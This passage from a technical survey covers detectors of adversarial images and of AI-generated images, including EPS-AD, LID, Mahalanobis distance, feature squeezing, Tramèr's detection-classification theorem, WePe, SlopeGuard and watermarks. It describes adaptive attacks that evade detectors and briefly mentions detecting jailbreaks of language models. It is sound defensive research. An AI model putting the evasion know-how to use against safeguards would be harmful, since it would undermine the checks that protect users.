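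In one experiment on ImageNet, replacing EPS with the raw image lowered the AUROC from nearly 1 to about 0.71 for all twelve attacks. Adding noise to the images before giving them to the diffusion model had a smaller effect. With perturbations of only 1/255, the AUROCs ranged from 0.926 to 0.996 without noise and from 0.955 to 1.000 with it.

The paper's theorem does not explain this improvement over pixels. It assumes that genuine images follow a Gaussian distribution with uncorrelated pixels of equal variance σ², and shows that a perturbation then shifts the expected EPS. But for such a distribution, the gradient is −(x − m)/σ², where m is the average image. This is a shifted and rescaled copy of the image, so it cannot make a perturbation easier to detect.

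A more likely explanation is that real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose images vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and an attack moves an image by 0.5 along the second. This change is small compared with ordinary variation in pixel space. But the gradient divides each deviation by the variance in its direction, so the attack changes the gradient by 0.5/0.01 = 50. The gradients of ordinary images have a standard deviation of 10 along the second direction and 0.1 along the first, so the attack stands out.

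### Results from 2023 and the adaptive attack

In 2023, EPS-AD detected standard attacks almost perfectly. With perturbations bounded by 4/255, its AUROC was at least 0.999 for all twelve attacks, including AutoAttack, on two convolutional networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. When the attacks targeted DeiT-S, a transformer classifier for ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.961 for one attack and at least 0.999 for the rest. Each test used 500 genuine and 500 adversarial images.

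EPS-AD's performance also did not depend on which classifier the attacker targeted. The researchers trained several older detectors on attacks against one ImageNet network, then tested them on attacks against another. For a common iterative attack, the AUROC of a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance between network features fell from 0.977 to 0.770, while that of EPS-AD remained at 1.000. EPS-AD also worked on CIFAR-10 photographs when its diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, with AUROCs between 0.966 and 0.999 for perturbations of 2/255.

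EPS-AD was slow on ImageNet. On one graphics card, it took 2.4 seconds per ImageNet image and 0.043 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while the older detectors took less than 0.1 seconds. Reducing ImageNet images to 128 by 128 pixels cut the time to 0.78 seconds with little loss of accuracy against the attack tested.

Shuhai Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the detector. The attack maximised

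classification loss − α · MMD²

so a larger α put more effort into evading detection. With α = 0, the attack fooled the classifier 96% of the time and the detector's AUROC was 1.000. With α = 1, the AUROC fell to 0.915, but the attack fooled the classifier only 4% of the time.

An attacker would choose a setting between these extremes. At α = 0.00001, the AUROC had fallen to 0.935, but the paper does not give the attack's success rate at that setting. If the success rate was still high, the detector was less secure than it appears at the two extremes. The paper's iterative attacks normally took only five steps, and a longer attack might have found images that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

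### Later uses of the method

Some of the same researchers moved from adversarial images to synthetic video. *Physics-Driven Spatiotemporal Modeling for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2025) trains a kernel on real and generated videos, then compares each new video with a set of real ones using the same single-sample MMD. MDMF followed this approach.

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) also uses EPS, adjusting purification for each image according to the length of its EPS vector. When the gradient from a single noise level was used instead, accuracy on genuine images still improved over ordinary purification, but accuracy under attack fell, in one case from 36.7% to 34.2%. The paper attributes this drop to the single gradient's sensitivity to the noise level, which EPS was meant to remove.

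The near-perfect results of 2023 cover a narrow range of attacks. The twelve attacks in the EPS tests all add a small, bounded perturbation to a photograph. An attack that adds visible raindrops or changes a picture through Stable Diffusion's decoder may not leave the same trace. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) warns that detectors designed for gradient-based attacks struggle with adversarial images made by generative models.

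### Training data and generalisation compared

Both methods learn from known fakes but score a suspect image by comparing it only with genuine ones. The table shows what each method needs and how well it generalised.

| | MDMF | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Detects | Generated images | Adversarial examples |
| Pre-trained network | DINOv2 | Diffusion model |
| Fakes used in training | Usually images from one generator | 20,000 images from two versions of one attack, at 1/255 |
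| Unseen fakes | Average AUROC from 0.778 to 0.957, depending on the benchmark | AUROC of at least 0.999 on ten other attacks on convolutional networks at 4/255 |

EPS-AD generalised better, but it had an easier task. Its training and test attacks all add small perturbations to genuine photographs, and the test perturbations in the table were four times as large as those in training. Generators differ more from one another than these attacks do, and a new one may not leave the flaws that MDMF's projection was trained to detect in ProGAN or Stable Diffusion images.

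The two methods are not interchangeable. EPS-AD relies on a diffusion model's estimate of which images are probable, so if that model had generated the suspect image, the image's gradients would probably look normal. MDMF learns to recognise flaws that generators leave, and a small perturbation to a real photograph may not resemble those flaws.

MDMF has no published test against an attacker who knows how it works. Boxuan Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker could try to evade it and recommend combining it with provenance metadata or watermarks. They also warn that false alarms can harm photographers and artists, and advise against treating the score as conclusive.

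## Other signals of adversarial alteration

The classifier under attack can provide evidence that an image is adversarial. Its hidden layers may represent an adversarial example differently from genuine images, and its prediction may change more easily under disturbance. Researchers developed many detectors based on such signals between 2017 and 2019. In their 2021 review, Aldahdooh and colleagues ran eight detectors on four image collections. They note that earlier surveys divided detectors into supervised ones, which train on adversarial examples, and unsupervised ones, which train only on genuine images. Supervised detectors can learn the traces of a known attack, but other attacks may leave different ones.

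### An extra class for adversarial examples

Grosse and colleagues trained the classifier to assign adversarial examples to a class of their own. A digit classifier, for example, then has eleven classes: the ten digits and "adversarial". They first trained an ordinary classifier and made adversarial examples from its training data. They then trained a new classifier on batches that were two-thirds genuine and one-third adversarial. The new classifier flags an image by assigning it to the extra class, so it needs no separate score or threshold.

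The test used new adversarial examples made against the new classifier. On handwritten digits, the classifier flagged more than 99.7% of fast gradient sign examples with a perturbation of 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. It flagged 84% of saliency-map examples and misclassified nearly all the rest. It wrongly flagged about 0.5% of genuine digits. Its accuracy on genuine digits was between 98.0% and 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the original classifier.

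Grosse and colleagues report detection rates above 80% on two of their three datasets, digits and blood samples. Only the digits are images. On the blood samples, the result depended heavily on the model. With the strongest perturbation, a logistic regression misclassified 87% of adversarial examples, while a small neural network misclassified 0.7%. On the third dataset, Android apps, the extra class did not stop the saliency-map attack, but the attack needed a 150% larger perturbation, changing 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3.

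Training a classifier on one attack did not always protect it against another. A digit classifier trained only on saliency-map examples misclassified about 3% of gradient examples with a perturbation of 0.275, but one trained only on gradient examples misclassified 90% of saliency-map examples. The gradient attack shifts every pixel, so a classifier can probably learn to recognise it without learning anything about attacks that change a few pixels.

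### Density and dropout uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, combined two scores. The first measures how closely an image resembles the training images of the class that the classifier assigned to it:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the image's embedding in the last hidden layer, σ is a bandwidth, and the sum covers the training images xᵢ of the predicted class. Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a cat photograph as a truck. The density over truck images would be low, but a density over all classes could look normal because the embedding may still lie near those of many cats.

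The second score uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in a network so that it does not rely too much on any of them. The detector leaves dropout on, runs the classifier T = 50 times on the same image, and measures how much the predictions vary:

U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ‖²

where ŷₜ is the list of class probabilities from run t. If two runs give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average squared length is 0.82 and the squared length of the average is 0.5, so U is 0.32. If both runs agree exactly, U is 0.

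The uncertainty and density scores respond to different attacks. An iterative attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image close to the boundary between classes, where predictions are unstable. On CIFAR-10, this attack raised the uncertainty of 83% of images. When the attack continued well past the boundary, it raised the uncertainty of only 4% but lowered the density of 99%.

A logistic regression on both scores had an overall AUROC of 0.926 on handwritten digits, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on photographed house numbers. Its lowest AUROC was 0.722, for the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10. The non-adversarial images included genuine ones with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbation, so detecting altered pixels was not enough to identify the adversarial images.

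### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The points around two images can be equally dense but arranged differently. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet of evenly spread points, doubling the radius of a circle encloses four times as many points, which gives a dimension of ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere encloses eight times as many, which gives a dimension of 3.

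Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k between an image and its k nearest genuine neighbours:

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimated dimension is about 1.7. If they are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 12.5. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the neighbours within a given radius are almost that far away, so similar distances indicate a high dimension.

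Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because genuine images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, and an attack can push an image off that surface in any direction. The altered image's neighbours may then come from several classes, which together span more dimensions than any one class. In a constructed example, an adversarial point had an LID of 4.36 and a normal point had an LID of 1.53, although both had a kernel density of 0.92.

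The detector computes the score in every layer of the classifier, usually using the image's 20 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 genuine images. A logistic regression trained on normal, noisy and adversarial images combines the scores from all layers. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.989 against an optimisation-based attack, compared with 0.938 for density and dropout uncertainty together. Against the fast gradient attack, the figures were 0.824 and 0.704.

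After training on the fast gradient attack alone, the LID detector also detected four unfamiliar attacks, with AUROCs between 0.823 and 0.933. The dropout detector's AUROC fell to 0.027 on the iterative attack that continues past the decision boundary. Predictions that far from the boundary are unusually stable, so the detector ranked almost every adversarial example as less suspicious than the genuine images.

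Ma and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the score and tried to lower it in one layer. The attack failed on at least 95.7% of 1,000 images when the detector used only that layer, and on all of them when it used every layer. But *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) reports that the score was ineffective for adversarial examples made on a different network and had limitations when the attack's confidence setting varied. Attacks not designed to evade the detector could thus make the detector less effective, which suggests that the informed attack was far from the strongest possible.

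### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

A deviation of a given size is more suspicious in a direction where genuine embeddings hardly vary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take this into account with the Mahalanobis distance:

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

f(x) is the image's embedding, μ_c is the mean embedding of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, so low values are suspicious. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and an image deviates from its nearest class mean by 1 in each. The squared distance is 1/4 + 1/0.25 = 4.25, and the less variable feature accounts for 4 of that total.

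Like FID, the score treats embeddings as Gaussian and summarises them by means and covariances, but does so within each class. Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the classifier's prediction, which supports treating the embeddings of each class as Gaussian.

The full method first changes the image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which helps separate normal images from abnormal ones. It then computes the score in several layers and combines these scores using weights learned from genuine and adversarial images. The table gives AUROCs for one network on CIFAR-10. The DeepFool attack looks for a small change that moves an image across the nearest class boundary. The last column gives results for a detector trained only on fast gradient sign examples.

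| Attack | Density and confidence | LID | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, trained on one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.812 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Iterative gradient | 0.823 | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.811 | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.559 | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.939 |

The Mahalanobis score did best here and in most of the other comparisons. The LID score of 0.822 is much lower than the 0.989 that Ma and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 against the same type of attack. The two teams used different networks, so a detector's performance on one classifier does not reliably predict its performance on another.

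The score also flags unfamiliar images that nobody has altered, so a flag is weak evidence of an attack. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the score separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.991. Gao and colleagues dropped MMD tests built on two of the features from single-image detectors because of a related problem with false alarms.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes the Mahalanobis distance as a standard score for detecting adversarial examples and applies it to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a language model's safeguards. The method fits a mean and a covariance matrix to the model's internal features for legitimate prompts, both harmless and harmful, then flags outliers. Because the formula requires inverting the covariance matrix, the method uses a stabilised estimate of it. The score worked well across several types of jailbreak,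 but the experiments used text prompts, so they provide only indirect evidence about altered images given to a vision-language model.

### Feature squeezing

A small perturbation may not survive a simplification that leaves the subject of a picture recognisable. *Feature squeezing* means simplifying an image in this way and checking whether the classifier's prediction changes. The score in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) is

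‖g(x) − g(s(x))‖₁

where g gives the class probabilities, s(x) is the simplified image, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. It ranges from 0 to 2. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "truck" 0.1 for the original, but 0.2 and 0.8 for the simplified copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

One simplification reduces the number of possible pixel values. With a single bit per pixel, a greyscale digit becomes black and white, so a change of 0.3 disappears wherever the original value was below 0.2 or above 0.8. Colour photographs need about four bits to stay easily recognisable. A second, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated altered pixels. A third averages similar patches from different parts of the picture. The detector uses several simplifications and keeps the highest score.

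The defender sets the threshold using only genuine images, choosing a value that at most 5% of them exceed. The best combinations detected 98% of successful adversarial examples on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they describe the best combination for each dataset, and a defender would have to choose one without knowing the attack.

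Results also varied greatly between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best combination detected every example from Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean-distance attack but only 21% from the fast gradient sign method. The first attack changed images by an average Euclidean distance of about 0.3, and the second by about 0.9. The squeezers probably removed the smaller changes more completely. The Gaussian MMD test, by contrast, missed the smaller perturbations.

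### Likelihood under a generative classifier

An ordinary classifier estimates how probable each label is for a given image. A generative classifier estimates how probable the image is for each label, p(x | y), and uses Bayes' rule to choose a label. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) built such classifiers from neural networks and used them to reject suspicious images in three ways.

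The first rule rejects an image if its overall probability p(x) is too low. The second uses the joint probability of the image and its predicted label, and rejects it if

−log p(x, y) > d_y + α·σ_y

where d_y and σ_y are the mean and standard deviation of the left-hand side for training images with label y, and α sets how strict the rule is. A cat that the classifier labels as a dog should fail this check, because it would be an improbable picture of a dog. The third rule compares the predicted class probabilities with their average for training images of the same class. It can reject ambiguous images whose overall probability is normal.

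The generative classifiers detected gradient attacks on handwritten digits when the perturbation was 0.3 or more, which is plainly visible. Detection was worse on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs. The first two rules failed there at a perturbation of 0.1 (about 25/255), even though the attack was visible and often succeeded.

The weakness may arise because the models represent natural photographs poorly, since two of the generative classifiers were less than 50% accurate on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. When Li and colleagues instead modelled the embeddings of an ordinary classifier, accuracy rose to about 90% and the joint-probability rule worked much better. They also tested an attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector, which lowered the detection rate but let the classifier label more of the images correctly. Tests of the expected perturbation score showed the same trade-off.

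### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Later attacks wholly or partly evaded several of these detectors, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports that many detectors failed even against attackers unaware of them. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a result that helps explain why strong detection is so difficult.

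Some detectors are classifiers that can also reject an image. Such a detector is robust on a genuine image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Tramèr showed that anyone who has such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2 on the same images.

Suppose ε is 8/255 and an attacker has changed a cat photograph by at most 4/255. The new classifier works as follows:

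1. It runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.

The search always succeeds because the detector accepts the original photograph, which is within 4/255 of the altered image. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within 4/255 of the altered one, so it is within 8/255 of the original. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the answer is "cat" whichever image the search finds.

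The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer valid message, so errors can be detected at twice the distance at which they can be corrected.

The new classifier is impractical because searching every nearby image would take far too long. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that data limits robust classification more than computing power does. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but do much worse on new ones.

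Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any other image within ε/2. It also rejects unaltered images on which the classifier is not robust, so it can be less accurate than the classifier on unaltered images.

### Checking strong detection claims

Tramèr's theorem allows a reader to compare a detection claim with what robust classifiers have achieved. From the detector's published error rates, a lower limit on its robust accuracy is

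1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + error rate on genuine images)

The reader then compares this implied robust accuracy with the accuracy of the best robust classifier at half the perturbation size. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a false-alarm rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and a classification error of 5% on perturbations of Euclidean length up to 4. These rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a length of 2, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only 10% at that length.

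Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. The table gives one comparison for each signal described above. "Euclidean" means a bound on the length of the whole change, and the other bounds apply to each pixel value.

| Signal | Images | Perturbation | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the perturbation |
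|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Handwritten digits | 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | 2.7, Euclidean | at least 43% | 36% |
| LID | Handwritten digits | 4.2, Euclidean | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0, Euclidean | at least 67% | 54% |
| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

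The designers of most of these detectors had tested them against a fixed list of attacks. Their error rates can be accurate for those attacks, but in the table they serve as estimates for the worst possible attack. A large gap between the last two columns therefore suggests that a stronger attack would defeat the detector. The comparison cannot prove this, since the detector might be a real breakthrough. In that case, Tramèr argues, its designers should also claim a breakthrough in robust classification, and other researchers should examine the detection result as sceptically as they would a robust classifier.

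The survey's claim that a detector for handwritten digits withstood changes with a Euclidean length of 8.9 was implausible even without the theorem. That length is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace an image of a 3 with a genuine image of an 8.

Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. One certified classifier was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector achieved 37% for changes of up to 8/255. When these limits were doubled to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%.

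The classifier figures in the table date from around 2021, so anyone checking a new detector should use current figures. The check also requires error rates at a particular threshold, so an AUROC alone is not enough.

The theorem covers any measure of change that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two images is never longer than a route through a third. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, a sticker-like region that an attacker can fill freely, does not satisfy this inequality. The theorem also does not apply to wholly generated images, because they have no original.

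## Other signals of synthetic generation

A detector can look for traces that a generator leaves in a wholly generated image. Some detectors disturb a network slightly and measure how much the image's embedding changes. Others measure the image's fine detail, try to regenerate the image, or apply a classifier trained on known fakes. Provenance methods instead rely on a mark that the generator's operator or the camera's maker adds deliberately.

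### Response to small changes in a network

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data reduces it. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* assumes that a network trained on a huge number of photographs has less of this uncertainty about photographs than about generated images. The paper's detector, WePe, measures the uncertainty by slightly changing the weights the network learned in training and checking how far an image's embedding moves. The embedding should barely move if the network has little uncertainty about that kind of image.

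WePe copies DINOv2 and adds random noise to the weights in the first 19 of its 24 blocks. Noise in the last blocks distorts the embeddings of photographs too much. The program embeds the suspect image with both versions of the network, scales both embeddings to length 1, and computes

u(x) = 2 − 2 · f(x; θ)·f(x; θ')

where θ stands for the original weights and θ' for the altered ones. The score u is the squared distance between the two embeddings. A photograph whose embeddings have a similarity of 0.98 scores 0.04, and a generated image with a similarity of 0.85 scores 0.30. The detector flags images that score above a threshold. It uses the same altered copy for every image, so it needs only two runs per image and takes 4.5 seconds for 100 images.

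Without training on generated images, WePe had an average AUROC of 0.880 over nine ImageNet generators, ranging from 0.771 for DiT to 0.942 for BigGAN. RIGID, which adds noise to the image instead of the network, averaged 0.836. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on real and generated images to widen the gap between them raised WePe's average to 0.956. Replacing DINOv2 with CLIP lowered the score of the version without fine-tuning to 0.848.

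The paper's theorem gives little support to the assumption. In its proof, photographs have a sensitivity near zero and generated images have a sensitivity of at least zero, which does not establish a gap. The evidence for a gap is experimental, and the gap shrinks as generators improve. On bedroom pictures, the AUROC was 0.953 for Projected GAN and 0.739 for ADM. The Fréchet distances between the DINOv2 embeddings of their images and those of photographs were 133 and 18, respectively. A network trained on more recent web images may also have learned from generated ones, which would weaken the signal further.

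WePe can mistake unfamiliar images for generated ones. It would wrongly flag human-made cartoons, for example, because they moved as much as generated images did. The same problem complicates a test in which the researchers added random noise to the generated images, as someone trying to evade detection might. RIGID's AUROC fell to 0.348, while WePe's rose to 0.901. But the researchers added no noise to the real images, so WePe may have scored higher because it detected the noise. It could wrongly flag noisy photographs for the same reason.

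In *Anomaly Score*, Hwang, Lee and Lee altered the image instead of the network, using an adversarial attack that moves the embedding as far as possible. DINOv2 embeddings moved by an average of 8.1 for ImageNet photographs and 12.9 for images from one generator. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 29.4 for real images and 30.3 for generated ones. That difference is statistically significant but probably too small to classify a single image. *RA-Det* (2026), a newer detector that also relies on the response to disturbance, was more accurate than three competitors on blurred and compressed images, but it was tested only on mild compression, down to JPEG quality 85.

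### The slope of an image's spectrum

Fu and colleagues, who compared whole sets of images by their spectral slope, also used the slope in SlopeGuard, a detector for single images. The program computes the slope from the picture's brightness values. For wave patterns of fineness ρ and log strength ℓ within a chosen range, the slope is

α = average of (ρ − ρ̄)(ℓ − ℓ̄) / average of (ρ − ρ̄)²

where ρ̄ and ℓ̄ are averages over the patterns. The program also adds a tiny constant to the denominator for stability. For three patterns with fineness 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and log strengths 5, 4 and 2, the slope is −15.

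No single threshold on the slope works for every generator, so SlopeGuard combines the slope with a CLIP embedding. It cuts the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, selects 49, and arranges them in a 7 by 7 grid. It then embeds the grid with a fine-tuned CLIP network, appends the grid's slope to the embedding, and passes the result to a classifier. During training, a penalty keeps the embeddings close to those of the original CLIP so that the network does not overfit to the training generators.

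Fu and colleagues trained SlopeGuard on 144,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ProGAN and an equal number of real images. It correctly classified 97.8% of images in the GenImage benchmark and 85.1% in AIGIBench, which covers 25 sources. Accuracy in AIGIBench was 93% to 94% for FLUX.1, Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3, none of which appeared in training. For five face-swapping programs, it ranged from 57.6% to 86.1%. On two collections from social media and online AI communities, it was 59.9% and 54.7%.

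Without the slope as an input to its classifier, SlopeGuard's accuracy on AIGIBench was 79.2%. Adding the slope of the original picture lowered it to 78.5%, while adding the slope of the rearranged patches raised it to 85.1%. Accuracy also depended on the strength of the training penalty. Changing the penalty by a quarter in either direction lowered accuracy to between 81% and 83%, which would erase most or all of SlopeGuard's 2.8-point lead over the next-best detector.

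Compression removed nearly all of the signal. When Fu and colleagues compressed each AIGIBench image with 50% probability, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 67.2%. If the detector's accuracy on uncompressed images stayed the same, its accuracy on the compressed images was only about 49%, no better than guessing. The same calculation for another benchmark, where accuracy fell from 97.5% to 73.4%, also gives 49%. Blurring, cropping and random noise reduced accuracy much less.

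### Reconstruction by a generator

Every picture from Stable Diffusion or a similar generator comes out of its decoder, while a photograph contains details that the decoder cannot reproduce exactly. AEROBLADE, a detector from 2024, passes the suspect image through the generator's encoder and decoder and measures the change. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) writes its score as

d(x, D(E(x)))

where E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and d is LPIPS, a measure of visual difference computed from a network's features. A low score suggests that the image is generated.

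DIRE (2023) uses the whole diffusion process. It works backwards from the image to the noise that would have produced it, regenerates the image from that noise, and trains a classifier on the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and regenerated images. This takes many steps, and *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) lists the computing time as a limitation.

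*Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) points out that performance depends on which model does the reconstruction, which is a more serious problem. In the GenImage results that the WePe paper reports, DIRE correctly classified 99.9% of the images for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 50.9% for ADM and 50.2% for BigGAN. AEROBLADE's figures were 87.5%, 67.2% and 52.5%. On the nine ImageNet generators, the average AUROC was 0.527 for DIRE and 0.579 for AEROBLADE, where chance is 0.5.

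Newer methods try to make the reconstruction error more informative. According to *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), HFI reduces the influence of the image's background, and RDD adds a second error, measured between the encoder's compressed version of the image and its compressed version of the reconstruction. *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) regenerates the image with strong guidance from a caption and measures how much its content changes. The content of a generated image may change less because a caption is more likely to cover everything important in it.

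A difference in file format between real and generated images can make these detectors look more robust than they are. GenImage's real images are JPEG files, and *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that one version of a reconstruction score seemed to improve when the test images were compressed. After the researchers re-saved all the images at JPEG quality 95, the AUROC of a second version fell from 0.835 to 0.775 with increasing compression, as expected. The first version still improved slightly, almost entirely because of BigGAN's enlarged low-resolution images.

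### Trained classifiers and current generators

The most common approach is to train a classifier on real and generated images. UniFD, for example, adds one trainable layer to fixed CLIP embeddings. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 such detectors in July 2026 on images from recent generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. A language model captioned each real photograph, and a generator made a fake from the caption. An automatic filter kept only pictures with high aesthetic scores, so the benchmark may be harder than ordinary uploads, which include obviously flawed fakes.

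Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and its accuracy on fakes, so guessing gives 50%. Several of the 17 detectors had reached 91% to 96% on GenImage, but on the newer wholly generated images they all scored between 50% and 80%. Many labelled almost everything as real. UniFD, for example, recognised about 99% of the real images but none of the fakes from Nano Banana 2 or GPT-Image 2.

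Detectors that worked on one generator's images failed on another's. ForgeLens caught 98.9% of the GPT-Image 2 pictures but none of those from Nano Banana 2. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), one detector was right on 95.1% of the scientific figures made by a GPT model but 11.6% of those made by a Banana model. These detectors have probably learned features specific to particular generators.

Jiang and colleagues also used six models to edit real photographs by removing an object, replacing one, or filling in a rectangle that covered 30% of the picture. The table gives balanced accuracy for several detectors before and after retraining on images from Qwen-Image, a recent generator. FPD is the researchers' own detector.

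| Detector | Wholly generated, original training | Wholly generated, retrained | Edited, original training | Edited, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFD | 49.8% | 79.0% | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| NPR | 67.5% | 89.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% |
| LTD | 56.0% | 92.8% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| DDA | 67.7% | 84.0% | 66.9% | 62.4% |
| DINO-Det | 76.5% | 92.6% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| FPD | 79.8% | 96.0% | 63.4% | 63.2% |

Newer training data largely fixed the problem for wholly generated pictures, although the test was easier because it included a later version of Qwen-Image. Retraining helped much less with edited photographs and made DDA worse. Most of an edited photograph is still real, so a detector that looks at the whole picture finds little unusual. PROBE, which Jiang and colleagues did not retrain, had the best result on edited images, at 70.8%. Its balanced accuracy was 91.5% for edits by Qwen's editing model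 but 61.7% for the filled rectangles. The editing model may leave traces across the whole picture, not only in the part it was meant to change.

Compression weakened the retrained detectors too. At JPEG quality 50, accuracy on the wholly generated set fell from 96.0% to 88.7% for FPD, from 92.8% to 78.3% for LTD and from 84.0% to 57.1% for DDA. At quality 90, these three detectors lost almost no accuracy. In SciFigDetect, however, even mild compression at quality 95 reduced UniFD's accuracy on scientific figures from 71.9% to 55.7%.

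*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) also tested resizing, on the 20 parts of AIGIBench that contain wholly generated images. The table gives balanced accuracy. CuRe is the paper's own detector, and all five detectors used their original decision rules.

| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | JPEG quality 50 | JPEG quality 30 | Resized to half scale |
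|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFD | 74.7% | 70.6% | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 67.7% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 74.2% | 70.5% | 75.4% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 81.9% | 74.7% | 92.7% |
| CuRe | 92.8% | 91.7% | 90.4% | 92.2% |

A detector that is robust to one kind of processing may not be robust to another. Resizing did not hurt GAPL, but strong compression lowered its score by 17 points. A social network may both resize and compress an upload, but this experiment applied only one kind of processing at a time. *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark of GPT-Image-2 pictures that contain text, such as posters and screenshots, also found that JPEG compression hurt its best detector the most.

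### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator's operator adds to each image and can later detect with a secret key. Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and SEAL place the signal in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. To detect it, a program runs the diffusion process backwards and examines the recovered noise. These methods require access to the generator's internals.

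Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, describe a watermark that needs only the generator's finished images:

1. The generator makes N candidate images for the same prompt.
2. A network embeds each candidate. The program divides the embedding space with M random planes and records which side of each plane the embedding falls on, which gives a code of M binary digits.
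3. The secret key assigns every possible code a random-looking score between 0 and 1.
4. The program releases a candidate whose code has a high score, with an adjustment for codes that several candidates share.

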